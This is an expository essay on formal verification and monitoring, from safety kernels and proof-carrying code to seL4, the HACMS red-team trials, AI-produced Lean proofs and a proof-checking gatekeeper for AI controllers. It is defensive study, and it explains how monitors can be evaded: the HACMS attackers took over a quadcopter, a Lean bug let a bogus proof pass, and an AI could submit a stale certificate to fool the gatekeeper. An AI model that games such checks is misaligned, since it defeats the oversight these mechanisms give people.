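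Ammann's work shows that the design is feasible on paper. It includes a formal specification, informal proofs and excerpts from an Ada program, but no proof that the program matches the specification. The printed excerpt swaps the possible values of two variables, the controller's mode and its error status. A compiler would catch that slip, but it illustrates the gap between design and code that Boyer and Moore had criticised in class A1. Rushby also cautions in his survey that the usual method of verification shows that a program does everything its specification requires, but not that it does nothing else, and a kernel meant to prevent faults of commission needs proof of both.

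Ammann also left out the work of deriving the right safety rules, while acknowledging that it was crucial. Rushby cited a study by Robyn Lutz of 197 potentially serious software faults that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Three were coding errors, and the other 194 came from the specifications of what components should do and how they should connect.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

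The traffic-light kernel enforced four rules, but Ammann did not ask which rules such mechanisms can enforce in general. Schneider answered that question in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt the program before it breaks a rule. This class includes reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls.

Schneider treated an *execution* as the finite or infinite sequence of events in one run of a program. The monitor is an automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a set of states. The program submits each event to the monitor before carrying it out. If the monitor's current state allows the event, the program performs it and the monitor moves to its next state. Otherwise the monitor halts the program.

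One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The rule might stop a downloaded program from leaking information, and a monitor needs only two states to enforce it.

| Monitor's state | Next event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Read a file | Allow it and change state to "File read" |
| No file read yet | Anything else | Allow it |
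| File read | Send a message | Halt the program |
| File read | Anything else | Allow it |

If a program tries to send, compute, read, compute and send again, the monitor allows the first four events and halts the program before the second send. Lampson's access matrix fits the same scheme, with the current set of rights as the monitor's state.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. In this formal sense, a safety property is a rule whose violation can be recognised from a finite part of one execution and cannot be undone. The proof derives three conditions from what a monitor can observe and do. Let p(σ) mean that the execution σ is acceptable.

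1. The monitor sees only the current execution. The rule must therefore be a test that each execution passes or fails on its own, and a program obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ it can produce.
2. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If the events so far, τ, are unacceptable, the monitor cannot let them stand in the hope that later events will put things right. So if p(τ) is false, p must also be false for every execution that begins with τ.
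3. The monitor has to act at some definite step. So if p(σ) is false, p must already be false for some finite beginning of σ.

A rule that meets all three conditions is by definition a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The ban on sending after reading meets the conditions because each execution passes or fails on its own, a violation occurs at the moment the forbidden message is sent, and no later event can undo the violation.

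Schneider's monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. If the seller has done nothing for a thousand steps after a payment, it might still provide the service at the next step, so it has not yet broken the rule. The same is true however long the seller waits, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the program would not help, because the customer would then never be served. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after a payment the seller may do nothing except serve the customer, but the seller can obey that rule by stopping altogether.

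A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. This is a safety property because a violation is clear once ten seconds have passed and nothing can undo it. But halting the program does not stop the clock, so a monitor cannot prevent the violation. If the limit were ten program steps, the monitor could halt the program in time.

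Schneider presented the theorem as a generalisation of Rushby's argument, which was informal and covered only operations that a kernel provides. Schneider also saw no obstacle to using these monitors in safety-critical systems, since the rules of such systems are mostly safety properties. The printer example suggests that this was too optimistic. Rushby's distinction between faults of commission and faults of omission is a better guide here. The rule that a reactor's software must order a shutdown within a fixed time of a high reading is also formally a safety property, but missing the deadline is a fault of omission, and a monitor that halts the software would make that omission certain.

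Schneider assumed that the monitor would be tamperproof and always invoked, as Anderson had required. Ensuring that it is always invoked can be hard. For example, a ban on sending works only if the designer has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The theorem, which concerns what an ideal monitor could do, does not use Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify.

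### Monitors that hold back and insert events

A monitor that halts every program at its first step enforces every safety property but is useless. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore requires a useful monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if its output always obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of what a program does whenever the program already obeys the rule.

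They then gave monitors more powers. Like Schneider's monitor, a *truncation automaton* can only halt the program. A *suppression automaton* can also delete single events and let the program continue, and an *insertion automaton* can add events of its own. An *edit automaton* can do all of these, so it can hold an event back and insert it later.

Their main example is a market where anyone who takes apples has to pay for them, before or afterwards. The events take(n) and pay(n) represent taking n apples and paying for n apples. A truncation automaton cannot handle a customer who takes three apples before paying. If it allows take(3), the program may end before the customer pays, and if it halts the program, it may stop an honest customer who was about to pay.

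An edit automaton holds back take(3) until the next event. If that event is pay(3), the automaton releases both together. If it is anything else, the automaton issues a warning and halts the program before any apples leave the shop. When a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment and lets other events, such as browsing, go ahead until the customer takes the apples. The automaton must be able to both delete and insert events, because it has to remove an event from its original place and put it back later.

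Ligatti and colleagues used the same method to prove that edit automata can enforce any rule that applies to single, finite executions and that a computer can check, including many rules that are not safety properties. The automaton holds back events until the whole sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them. If the program ends first, the automaton has released only the longest beginning that obeyed the rule.

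This does not contradict Schneider's theorem, because the extra power depends on what counts as preserving a program's meaning. Ligatti and colleagues distinguished two standards. *Effective* enforcement allows the monitor to change the sequence of events as long as the result is equivalent to the original. *Precise* enforcement requires that, when a program obeys the policy, the monitor pass on each event before considering the next. If the program could produce any sequence of events, all four kinds of automaton can precisely enforce only safety properties.

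The precise standard is often right for interactive programs. A program that asks for a sensor reading may need the answer before it can choose its next step, so a monitor cannot hold the request back. A delayed brake command is also not equivalent to a prompt one. Holding events back works much better for purchases and database updates, which can wait until a transaction is complete, than for controlling machinery.

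Inserting events lets a monitor take a needed action itself, but three difficulties keep this from fully solving Rushby's problem of omission. In one example from *Edit Automata*, a passenger boards a San Francisco cable car without showing a ticket, and the monitor inserts the missing step. First, the monitor must be able to perform the action in time, and Ligatti and colleagues warned that a real-time system may not allow this. Second, their automata act only when the program proposes an event, so they cannot insert anything if the program proposes nothing. A timer can trigger the insertion, but the monitor must then know the right action to take, which adds to the software that someone has to verify. Third, Ligatti and colleagues assumed that a program that has done nothing has broken no rule, which is reasonable for a shop but false for an aircraft in flight.

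### What a single execution cannot reveal

Holding events back gives a monitor more time to check an execution, but the monitor still observes only that one execution. Some rules concern the whole set of executions a program could produce. Schneider's example is information flow, which is what an observer can learn about a secret from a program's behaviour.

One example is a program that holds a secret bit and prints one bit. In the version that leaks nothing, the printed bit is random, so four executions are possible.

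| Secret bit | Printed bit | Possible in the random program | Possible in the leaking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The leaking program prints the secret bit, while the random program prints a random bit. Both can print 1 when the secret is 1, so a monitor that observes this execution cannot distinguish them. The first program leaks because it has no executions in which the printed bit differs from the secret. A monitor could create the same leak by halting the random program whenever it was about to print a bit that differed from the secret. Anyone who then saw a printed bit would know the secret. Removing executions can never break a safety property, so the absence of leaks is not a safety property.

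A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on printing anything after reading the secret, but this also stops harmless programs. The military rules on reading and writing were substitutes of this kind, though information could still leak through covert channels.

Limits on averages and probabilities raise a similar difficulty. Rushby's survey gives the example of a requirement that the average response time be under one minute. If the average covers each execution separately, a monitor can tell whether an execution passes. If it covers all executions together, an execution averaging ten minutes may be acceptable if others are fast enough.

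Now suppose the rule is that the probability of serious harm must be below one in a billion per hour, the kind of limit that a gatekeeper's verifier may have to establish. A single execution cannot prove that the system obeyed or broke this rule, because the rule concerns how often harm would occur across all the situations the system might meet. Even an execution in which harm occurs may be the rare exception that the rule allows.

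Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a low limit on failures either. Rushby reported that engineers need about as many hours of testing without a failure as the typical time to failure they want to show. For one failure in a billion hours, that is a little over 114,000 years. A shorter test can support the claim only if engineers already had strong reason to believe it, so most of the confidence has to come from analysing the design.

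A monitor can enforce a substitute for this rule too. Before each action, it could calculate the probability of harm and refuse the action if that probability exceeds a limit. A limit on each action is not enough, because small risks add up. A thousand actions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, have a 63 percent chance of causing it at least once. The monitor could instead add up the calculated risks and halt the program before the total exceeds a fixed limit. The chance of at least one harmful event is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, provided each calculation accounts for what has already happened.

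This rule is a safety property, but it concerns calculated probabilities, which may be wrong. Rushby described a weapon that could be released only after it had received many independent code sequences. An analysis concluded that the probability of accidental authorisation was less than one in 2^429. But if a single flag bit in the processor stuck at zero, the software would accept any code.

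## Small proof checkers and verified kernels, 1996 to 2026

A monitor observes one execution of a program at a time, whereas a proof about the program covers every possible execution. But proofs took a lot of work to produce, and the programs that searched for them were too large for anyone to analyse completely, so these programs could not be part of a small trusted base. The solution was to let an untrusted person or program search for the proof and have a small trusted program check it.

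A proof certificate is evidence that lets a simple program confirm a claim without repeating the search that produced it. For example, a program can factorise 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, which fails 22 times before 83 works. Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, so the two factors are a certificate. An algorithm that supplies a certificate with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. Its users don't need to trust the algorithm or the computer it ran on, because a wrong answer fails the check.

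The checker must also confirm that both factors are greater than one, because if it only multiplied them, it would accept 1 × 8,051 as evidence that 8,051 is not prime. Even with both checks, the certificate does not show that 83 and 97 are prime.

It is usually harder to certify that something does not exist than that it does. For example, a solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If it finds them, a checker can substitute them into the formula. If it reports that there are none, it has to supply a log of its reasoning, which can be very long. Certifying that a program never does anything forbidden is harder for the same reason, because it requires showing that no forbidden behavior exists.

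### Proof-carrying code

An operating system can run faster if users install small programs inside its kernel, but a program there can reach all of memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel accept such a program only if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed the kernel's rules. They called this *proof-carrying code*.

In one of their examples, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. Each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero, and may not access other entries.

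The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. It includes a precondition, which lists what will be true when the kernel starts the program. Here, a register will hold the address of the tag, both words will be readable, and the data word will be writable if the tag is not zero. The policy also includes the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use, and a *verification-condition generator*, a program that converts machine code into a formula. A proof of that formula guarantees that the code is safe.

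The user then writes a program that, in this example, adds one to the data word if the tag allows it. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for each instruction that uses memory.

| Instruction | Condition it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute the address of the data word | none |
| 2. Read the data word | the data word is readable |
| 3. Read the tag | the tag is readable |
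| 4. Add one to the data | none |
| 5. If the tag is zero, skip instruction 6 | the condition for instruction 6 applies only if the tag is not zero |
| 6. Write the data back | the data word is writable |
| 7. Return | none |

If a is the address of the tag, the data word is at a + 8. The conditions combine into one formula, which must hold for every a and every state of memory that satisfy the precondition:

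readable(a + 8) and readable(a) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8)).

The user has to prove this formula. Most of it follows directly from the precondition. But the program finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and later subtracting 8, so the proof must also show that this produces the original address in the processor's 64-bit arithmetic.

Finally, the user sends the code and the proof to the kernel. The kernel runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example. Once the proof passes, the kernel can run the program without checking its memory accesses.

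The kernel generates the formula itself because both the code and the proof are untrusted. Suppose an attacker deletes instruction 5, which tests the tag. The formula now requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. That does not follow from the precondition, so the old proof fails, nobody can construct a new one, and the kernel rejects the program. If a changed program still has a valid proof, it obeys the policy, so the change does no harm that the policy prohibits.

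This is a static check, because the kernel approves the whole program before it runs. It is closely related to Schneider's monitors. Necula and Lee defined safety using an imaginary processor that stops before any forbidden memory access. The proof shows that this processor would never stop while running the program, so a real processor without the checks behaves the same way.

Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that select which network messages a user receives. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help. The checker took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones run by a standard interpreter that checked each step.

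Proofs were harder to find for other programs. A 39-instruction checksum routine contained a loop, and someone had to work out by hand a condition that held on every pass through it. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program. Necula and Lee pointed out that a user who gets stuck can add a runtime check, which makes the program slower but easier to prove safe.

### What the checker's size leaves out

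Besides those five pages of C, the kernel's owner had to trust the policy and the verification-condition generator, which had 23,000 lines in a later system by Necula.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues tried to find out how small the whole trusted base could be. They used no generator and defined safety directly, counting a program as safe if it never executes an illegal instruction or uses memory outside a given range. To state this precisely, they had to describe in logic how a Sparc processor decodes and executes its instructions.

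| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the processor | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Total | 2,668 |

More than half of the trusted base describes the processor. This description serves the proof checker as a world model serves a gatekeeper, and the checker cannot detect errors in it. If the description gives the wrong effect for an instruction, the checker may approve an unsafe program on the basis of a valid proof. A false axiom is worse because it may allow a proof of anything. The definitions and lemmas that a producer introduces inside a proof do not need to be trusted, since the checker verifies each one before using it.

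Appel and colleagues also considered attacks on the checker. The logician Randy Pollack had thought it unlikely that a compiler bug would make a checker accept a false proof. They agreed that this was unlikely to happen by accident, but replied that an attacker could study the checker and its compiler, find a bug and design a proof to exploit it. They therefore used no outside code except two basic operating-system calls, one to read the program and its proof and one to quit if the proof is invalid. The compiled checker had only 3,900 instructions, so a determined person could compare them with the source code.

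They also suggested running several independently written checkers on the same proof, which guards against a bug in one checker but not against a mistake in their single specification. Yong Kiam Tan describes another way to deal with the compiler. With CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, developers can verify and compile a checker entirely inside a theorem prover, so the proof applies to the machine code, though they must still trust the theorem prover.

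A *proof assistant*, a program mathematicians use to write proofs that a computer can check, is divided in a similar way. Most of its code helps people find proofs, but a small part, also called a kernel, checks every step. A mistake in the rest of the code may prevent someone from finding a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

Metamath is the extreme case, a proof language so simple that one programmer wrote a checker for it in 350 lines of Python. The program can check a library of about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. Lean, a more convenient proof assistant, has a much larger kernel. The mathematician Floris van Doorn (2025) tentatively put it at about 20,000 lines, and independent checkers for Lean at 6,000 to 8,000. Lean's developers did not aim to make the kernel as small as possible.

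### seL4, a verified operating-system kernel

Proof-carrying code protects an operating system from programs that users add, but the system's kernel must also be correct. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed to be the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel was correct, down to its C code.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only the most essential functions run with unlimited access to the hardware. Device drivers run as ordinary programs. In *Kernel Development for High Assurance*, written during the project, Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues gave two reasons for attempting the proof: kernels had become small, and theorem provers had become more powerful.

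The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is the code that runs. The team proved that the C program does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows. Like Ammann's formula for the traffic-light kernel, the result holds whatever other programs do, including malicious ones.

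The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and its proof had 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could use. Other uses of the kernel had exposed 16 defects before serious work on the C proof began, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they could still crash the kernel or make it insecure.

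The 11 person-years spent on the 7,500 lines of C that the seL4 proof covers come to about three lines a day, at 220 working days a year. Specialists in the 1980s verified two to six lines a day, so the seL4 team did not succeed by working faster. It had better tools, but it also had far less code to verify than the builders of the VAX kernel, which had almost 50,000 statements.

Anderson had wanted a new demonstration after every update, which could also take a lot of work. Small local changes needed little new proof, but when the team added interrupts and a new way of managing memory, it spent 1.5 to 2 person-years verifying the kernel again.

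Klein and colleagues assumed in their proof that the C compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. They also left out the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. Because seL4 lets programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, any such program that matters for security belongs to the trusted base.

Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic might expect the verified program to have exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answered that the specification uses simpler concepts and, in the same notation, is a third as long as the C code. People still have to check the specification for mistakes, but these differences make mistakes easier to find.

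### The HACMS trials

The next test was on aircraft. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project by DARPA, the successor to ARPA, to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. The project's air team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

At the start, DARPA gave a "red team" of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

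The air team then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that rules out common memory errors, producing about 80,000 lines of what the project called high-assurance code. The proofs were much less detailed than seL4's, but they showed that the software used memory safely, that it discarded malformed or improperly authenticated messages, and that every valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time it could not break in.

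In the second phase, the quadcopter had two computers. One controlled the flight. The other communicated with the ground and ran seL4, which kept the verified software in one partition and unverified software (Linux and a camera program) in the other. Boeing set up the helicopter's software in a similar way. DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or affect the flight.

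In the third phase, the air team added a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. It proved the monitor's code correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, malware from a disloyal maintenance worker or inside a camera could not make the helicopter leave its area. The monitor is close to what the Anderson panel wanted, except that it controls a helicopter's movement rather than access to a file.

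Anderson had argued that an unsuccessful attack proves little, and six weeks is a short time. Still, the attackers had every document that might have helped them. They were looking for gaps between the proofs and the real machine, which no proof can rule out. The trials did not cover attacks on the hardware, which the programme assumed to be correct, or attacks that needed physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter.

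Fisher and colleagues also give an example of an assumption that failed. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. The researchers used about six years of processor time searching for wrong code from the verified part and found none.

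### AI and the falling cost of proof

HACMS was selective about what to verify because few people could write formal proofs. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at under 5,000. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an early trial of Anthropic's coding agent, which could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

By 2026 AI agents were producing formal proofs on a far larger scale. In September, Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to a more detailed report from Anthropic. That is more than five times the size of Lean's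 main library of mathematics, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's software.

The software, Prove2Me, stored the project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Many agents could work on different statements at once, and none had to trust the others because Lean checked each agent's work.

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer, at about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Fifteen people had earlier taken six years to formalise one part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem. In early September, Han (2026) reported in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise more than that in seven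 months. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, thought a complete formal proof of the classification was still a long way off.

Less than eight weeks later, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and that the proof has about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the work uncovered a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, so the team used a different argument.

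These projects started from proofs that people had already written. Line counts also exaggerate the difference from earlier work, since about 2.5 million of the lines in Anthropic's proof are software-generated boilerplate. Even so, a few people can now do in weeks what would have taken large teams many years.

AI has also made software proofs easier to produce. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed zlib's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct, though "correct" here means only what the proved theorem states.

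### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A reader can rely on Anthropic's proof without reading its 13 million lines, but does need to know that the theorem stated in Lean is Fermat's Last Theorem. This is easy to confirm because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If the definition of one of them were wrong, the proof would establish a different theorem.

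The reader also has to accept the axioms. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined Anthropic's proof and said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. An axiom added just to get past a difficult step would have made the result much weaker.

The checking software can have faults as well. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which showed that a bug could make Lean display a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers included a fix in the next release candidate. Anyone who relies on Lean's checkmarks trusts all the software that produces them, including software outside the kernel. Lean can export a proof to an independent checker, which reduces the risk in the way Appel and colleagues recommended.

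As proofs become easier to produce, trust increasingly depends on what people ask the AI to prove. Nora Ammann, who directs a British government programme on AI safety (and is not the Ammann of the traffic-light kernel), makes this point in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The larger the proofs become, the more carefully people need to examine the specifications and assumptions. Correctness is harder to specify for some programs than for others. Fisher and colleagues observed that a compiler is correct if its output means the same as its input, but that a microkernel's correctness has no such short definition.

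Even a short specification can omit something important. The zlib theorem that de Moura showed in a later talk states that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. It does not cover what the decompressor does with a corrupt or malicious file. It also does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two programs that only copied their input would satisfy it.

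## The gatekeeper proposal and its revision, 2023 to 2026

The proofs about seL4 and zlib cover what a program computes, but not what happens when its output opens a valve or charges a battery. Safety kernels have a similar limit. Starting in 2023, AI safety researchers proposed extending the guarantee by adding a mathematical description of the world outside the computer.

### Proof before action

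The idea grew out of proof-carrying code. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted AI to discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it met a human-controlled specification. Powerful hardware would run only programs with such proofs. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. They expected these programs generally not to be neural networks, whose inner workings seemed too messy to verify.

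They applied the same rule to machines. In what they called a *provable contract*, secure hardware confirms that an action complies with a formal specification before a device carries it out. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. With provable contracts, the design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off without one.

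It is hard to say what such a proof must show, because "safe for humans" has no agreed formal definition. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

They also argued that only proof would be enough against a very capable adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument holds in principle for the computer, since someone could check all its states, though the proof might be far too long to find. But a DNA synthesiser would harm people through biology, and the theorem does not supply axioms that describe biology.

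### World model, safety specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a larger group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark made the description of the world a separate component. In a later defence of the paper, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one co-author presents it as describing a family of approaches with a common architecture rather than one design.

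All guaranteed-safe AI approaches combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model defines the possible states of some part of the world and a rule for how they change. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its Safeguarded AI programme around this architecture. The programme's first director, Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design* (2024). Developers usually test AI models by asking them a finite set of questions or having skilled people try to provoke dangerous answers. Dalrymple objected to these tests for the same reason that Anderson distrusted tiger teams. He wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions.

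Dalrymple described the gatekeeper as an AI with three parts built from frontier models. One part helps experts write the world model and the specification. Another searches for proofs and produces certificates. The third is a training process that turns a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. This is not a small mechanism, but Dalrymple did not ask anyone to trust most of it, because a formally verified proof checker would confirm the certificates and teams of people would audit the world model.

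*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component on a scale. At W0 there is no explicit world model, and at W1 a trained black box simulates the world. At W2 a trained system generates candidate causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At W3 human experts fully audit the models, and at W4 someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple aimed for W2 to W4. The scale for safety specifications runs from no specification to one that captures everything people might want in every situation.

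For verifiers, the programme was concerned with four levels.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| V6 | Estimates from approximate but coherent reasoning about the world model |
| V7 | The same, with a search for the worst case wherever the model gives a range of possibilities but no probabilities |
| V8 | Estimates of probability with a practical limit on their error after a finite amount of computing |
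| V9 | An upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification that is certain to hold in the model, with some form of proof certificate |

Dalrymple counted methods at V7, V8 and V9 as guaranteed-safe. The programme had at first sought only limits that were certain to hold, but he relaxed this requirement after public feedback. The change matters because a V7 estimate may be correct only asymptotically. Such an estimate approaches the right answer as the verifier does more computing, but nobody can say how far off it is when a decision is due. V9 comes closest to the complete assurance Anderson wanted, because a simple program could check its certificate.

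### One decision, step by step

One use Dalrymple considered was real-time control of an electricity supply, which energy storage makes more complex. A hypothetical battery on such a grid shows how a gatekeeper would work.

The battery holds 70 megawatt-hours (MWh), and its charge must stay between 0 and 100. At each step, an AI system commands it to charge or discharge by some amount. Customers and solar panels also add or remove up to 5 MWh, which the AI does not control. If x is the present charge, u the command and d the disturbance, the world model is

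next charge = x + u + d, where d is between −5 and 5.

The model gives no probabilities for d, so the verifier has to allow for the worst case in each direction. The safety specification requires the next charge to be between 0 and 100 for every possible d.

| AI's command | Lowest possible charge | Highest possible charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 85 | 95 | pass |
| +25 | 90 | 100 | pass |
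| +28 | 93 | 103 | refuse |
| −68 | −3 | 7 | refuse |

The AI first proposes +20. An untrusted program produces a certificate, which here is only the calculation that 70 + 20 − 5 = 85 and 70 + 20 + 5 = 95. The proof checker confirms the arithmetic. It must also confirm that the certificate applies to this command and the battery's present charge, or an AI could submit an old certificate with a new command. For the same reason, the proof-carrying code kernel generated its own formula from the code it received. Both checks pass, so the checker accepts the certificate and the command goes to the battery.

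If the AI proposes +28, no valid certificate exists. The command might have been harmless, since the battery overfills only if the disturbance is above 2, but the gatekeeper refuses it because the specification covers every disturbance the model allows. The refusal may mean missing a chance to store cheap power.

After a refusal, something else has to control the battery, so Dalrymple wanted a *backup policy*, a second controller that performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Doing nothing would not always be safe, because at a charge of 98 a disturbance of 5 would overfill the battery. A suitable backup could move the charge towards 50 by up to 10 MWh per step. From 98 it would aim for 88, and disturbances would leave the charge between 83 and 93. This backup would keep the battery within its limits even if disturbances reached 10, twice the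 maximum in the model.

The last part of the design is a monitor that compares observations with the world model. After the command of +20, the model predicts a charge between 85 and 95. If the sensor reads 97, the battery has not overfilled, but the disturbance must have been 7, above the model's limit of 5. Dalrymple wanted monitors to detect such anomalies, especially those that affect the assumptions of a safety proof. The monitor detects the error only after the command has taken effect, so it cannot prevent the first unexpected result, but in this case it gives a warning while the battery still has room.

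### Static and runtime checks

The gatekeeper in this example checks at runtime, approving each command as the AI proposes it. A static check would instead approve the AI's whole controller before anyone connects it to the battery.

For a simple controller, the static check is easy. Suppose the controller always commands half the difference between 60 and the present charge. The next charge is then

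x + (60 − x)/2 + d = 30 + x/2 + d.

If x is between 0 and 100, this is always between 25 and 85. One line of algebra proves the bound for every charge and disturbance, so the controller needs no gatekeeper while it runs, provided the model is right.

A neural network that also takes in prices, weather and the state of the grid has no such formula. Checking every case in advance might take an exponential amount of computing, while a runtime check covers only the case that has arisen. Dalrymple gave this as the main advantage of runtime verification, which requires a verifier fast enough to keep up with the system. He also proposed using the verifier in training, either to exclude actions it would reject or to supply examples of failure for the network to learn from.

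The two kinds of check work best together. The runtime check shows that one command is safe for one step, and a static proof can show that the gatekeeper and the backup keep the battery safe at every step. The proof is by induction, as in Bell and LaPadula's theorem. The charge starts between 0 and 100, and every command that passes the check or comes from the backup keeps it there. The charge therefore stays in that range whatever the AI proposes, so nobody has to analyse the AI.

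The proof depends on how strong the backup is. If the equipment could move only 3 MWh per step, a run of disturbances at +5 would raise the charge by 2 MWh per step even with the backup discharging at its full rate. Starting from 70, the battery could be full after 15 steps and over its limit after 16. The gatekeeper would then have to look many steps ahead and could guarantee safety only for a limited period. Dalrymple asked only for guarantees over a finite period, perhaps because many real systems are like this weaker battery.

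### Specifications that cover more than one run

The battery rule is a safety property in the formal sense, because anyone watching one run can see when the charge leaves its limits. Dalrymple wanted to certify more ambitious claims. A typical one has the form

if A holds at time t₀, then the probability that B holds at time t₁ lies between p and q.

A claim of this kind is about all the runs that could follow from A, so by Schneider's theorem, a monitor that only watches one run and halts it cannot enforce the claim.

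Suppose the model now gives each disturbance a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 5 MWh in either direction, and the specification allows at most a 1 percent chance of leaving the limits in a day of 24 steps. The gatekeeper's usual check limits the risk to 0.1 percent per step, so it can guarantee only that the day's risk is at most 2.4 percent, which is too high. The AI might be much safer than that because it keeps the charge near the middle, but a check on one command cannot show this, since the day's risk depends on commands that the AI has not yet given. A static proof about the controller covers those commands too. Without such a proof, the gatekeeper would have to keep the day's total risk within a fixed allowance and refuse some commands that the AI could safely have carried out.

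Counterfactual specifications compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. In the battery example, if the charge is 70, the AI commands +28 and the disturbance is 5, the battery reaches 103. With the same disturbance and no command it would have reached 75, so the AI caused the overflow. If the charge is 98 and the AI commands nothing, the same disturbance also brings the battery to 103, but the AI did not cause the overflow.

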